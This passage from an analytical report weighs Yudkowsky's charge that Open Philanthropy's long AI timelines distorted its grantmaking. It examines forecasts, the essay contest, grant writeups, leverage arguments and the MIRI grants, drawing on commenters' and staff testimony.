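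Another commenter tried to work out Yudkowsky's implied forecast. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, though he said the bet was not very serious. In December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived that month might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Together these suggest a median of 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had told Cotra her dates were too late only because people insisted he name a direction.

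That position is coherent, but it makes the charge about publicity harder to apply. Open Philanthropy could have published a short warning that nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive and that it might be soon. Karnofsky's first post on timelines, in 2016, was fairly close to this. He admitted that there was no solid basis for an estimate but still urged people to prepare for early arrival.

#### The worldviews contest

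Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's contest for essays that might change its views on AI. He said it had predictably awarded all the prize money to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, and that opinion later moved the other way. He took this as a sign that the organisation wanted to look daring but welcomed criticism only when it called for less extreme views.

At least one reader drew a related conclusion at the time. In a comment on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the reader asked the organisers to state their current views on the danger at the top of the post, arguing that the awards otherwise made it look as though Open Philanthropy was deciding the problem was less urgent just when it had become most pressing.

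A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the contest revealed much about the organisation. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy would not have run it if the cryptocurrency company FTX had not started it and then collapsed, and had the impression that staff were not excited by the entries.

A one-sided set of winners does not by itself establish Yudkowsky's explanation. If 90% of the essays argued for later dates or lower risk, and the judges chose six winners without regard to their conclusions, there would be a 53% chance that all six argued that way. Judges may also reward a clear argument they disagree with. The awards came in 2023, after the cut-off Yudkowsky set for other people's evidence, so they are at best indirect evidence about how staff behaved before ChatGPT.

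### What it funded

Shlegeris replied most directly to the claim about money. His sense was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky had described. Many staff gave those scenarios extra attention because they thought them easier to influence. Shlegeris argued that even if all staff had considered short timelines unlikely, the possibility could still have greatly influenced their decisions.

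He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the 10% estimate was important to the priority of the cause. Dewey's twenty-year criterion and the leverage argument on the OpenAI page also support his position. These documents contradict any claim that Open Philanthropy simply planned for AI in thirty years.

The published grant writeups do not establish that most of the money was aimed at the possibility of advanced AI arriving early. This report examined the writeups of 32 grants made from 2016 to 2021, which total about $184 million. Only the writeup for the $30 million OpenAI grant, 16% of the total, gives the twenty-year window as a reason for spending more. Shlegeris may still be right, because the public pages leave out so much, but for the rest of the money his claim depends mainly on his word and that of other people who knew the staff.

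The grant database is also incomplete. One commenter searched it for forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned and concluded that Open Philanthropy had not paid for them. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the commenter missed the payment because it went directly to Hypermind, the company that ran the forecasts.

#### How much would a shorter median have changed?

Shlegeris also argued that Open Philanthropy would have made very different grants if it had assumed that AI was more than thirty years away and the risk was below 10%. This is probably true, but someone with a thirty-year median should not assume that AI is that far away. They give arrival within thirty years a 50% chance and would devote about half of their effort to that possibility even if early scenarios were no easier to influence. Karnofsky's later median still left more than a one-in-three chance of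 arrival within thirty years. If a grant did twice as much good in those scenarios as in later ones, early arrival would account for most of the grant's expected value.

Shlegeris's claim is therefore compatible with the beliefs Yudkowsky attributed to the organisation. A better comparison is with a funder that expected AI in about fifteen years. The former CHAI researcher thought that this expectation would have made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always want to act on the scenarios in which AI arrives early, which are more dangerous.

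The leverage argument implies that a large difference in timelines can have a limited effect on grant choices. When a grant does nine times as much good if AI arrives early, early arrival accounts for half of the grant's expected value for a funder who gives it a 10% chance, and 93% for a funder who gives it a 60% chance. The second funder thinks early arrival is six times as likely but gives it less than twice as much weight. The two might well choose the same technical work if it is useful on any timeline, but they would disagree about projects that need twenty years to produce results.

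Karnofsky denied that good decisions require good predictions. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge unwanted risks, but works much less on a full forecast of its price. Between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He wanted it to take the best opportunities available under each assumption.

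He did describe a disagreement about money. He recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted more aggressive funding of alignment research and less effort on policy, and that some also wanted Open Philanthropy to treat the amount it gave away as a number to maximise. He did not wish the organisation had done more to maximise that number, even if AGI turned out to be a year away.

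If longer timelines changed how the money was distributed, the effect would likely appear in the split between policy and technical research. CSET, a policy think tank, received about three quarters of the money in the writeups from 2018 to 2021. A funder with shorter timelines might have sent some of that to laboratories or universities. But Karnofsky defended the overall choice on other grounds, and someone with short timelines could also think that governments needed good advice quickly. His testimony shows that people who disagreed about dates tended to disagree about grants, but it is harder to tell whether the dates caused the disagreement.

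#### Pleasing the funder

Yudkowsky thought the damage went beyond the choice of grants. He expected that if a funder told researchers that AI was probably many years away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but offered to pay for some papers just in case, most of those papers would do more harm than good. Some applicants would learn what the funder wanted to hear, and the funder would select others who already agreed. Shlegeris called this a poor description of how the relevant staff thought.

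The former CHAI researcher recalled a conversation at CHAI in which someone from Open Philanthropy refused to state an opinion because they did not want grantees to adjust their views to match it. The researcher found this frustrating and argued that CHAI's staff were too opinionated to be swayed. The refusal seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's account of staff telling MIRI which premises to address, but both accounts could be true, since different staff may have behaved differently. The researcher also conceded that some grantees might have conformed anyway.

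Yudkowsky suggested that the superforecasters' low expectations for AI were another case of people telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. He recalled them giving only a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter who checked the report on the forecasting tournament found that the figure was at least 5%, and pointed out that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's own staff. If they had wanted to please the funder, they should have predicted faster progress. Steinhardt added that some very good forecasters who specialised in AI had also underestimated progress. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the superforecasters might simply have been worse at forecasting AI than he had thought.

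#### MIRI's own grants

The grant writeups offer little support for the claim about MIRI's prospects, the part of the charge they can best test. Open Philanthropy made four grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020, totaling about $14.6 million, all before Cotra released her draft and Carlsmith released his report. The outlook behind those reports may have predated them, and staff may have applied it to later requests. But in the writeups, Open Philanthropy gives other reasons for the amounts, mainly doubts about the research and, for the last two grants, a committee vote.

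Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy had kept its distance from MIRI to protect its reputation, and repeated a rumour that academics had told its staff that MIRI's researchers were cranks. The rumour is hearsay, but the 2017 MIRI writeup confirms that staff had worried about appearances.

Those writeups contain only one argument about dates. In 2016, the technical advisors doubted that MIRI's main research would help if AI came early. This counted against MIRI, but for the opposite reason to the one Yudkowsky gave. A funder that shared the doubt would have had more reason to reject that research programme if its median timeline had been shorter.
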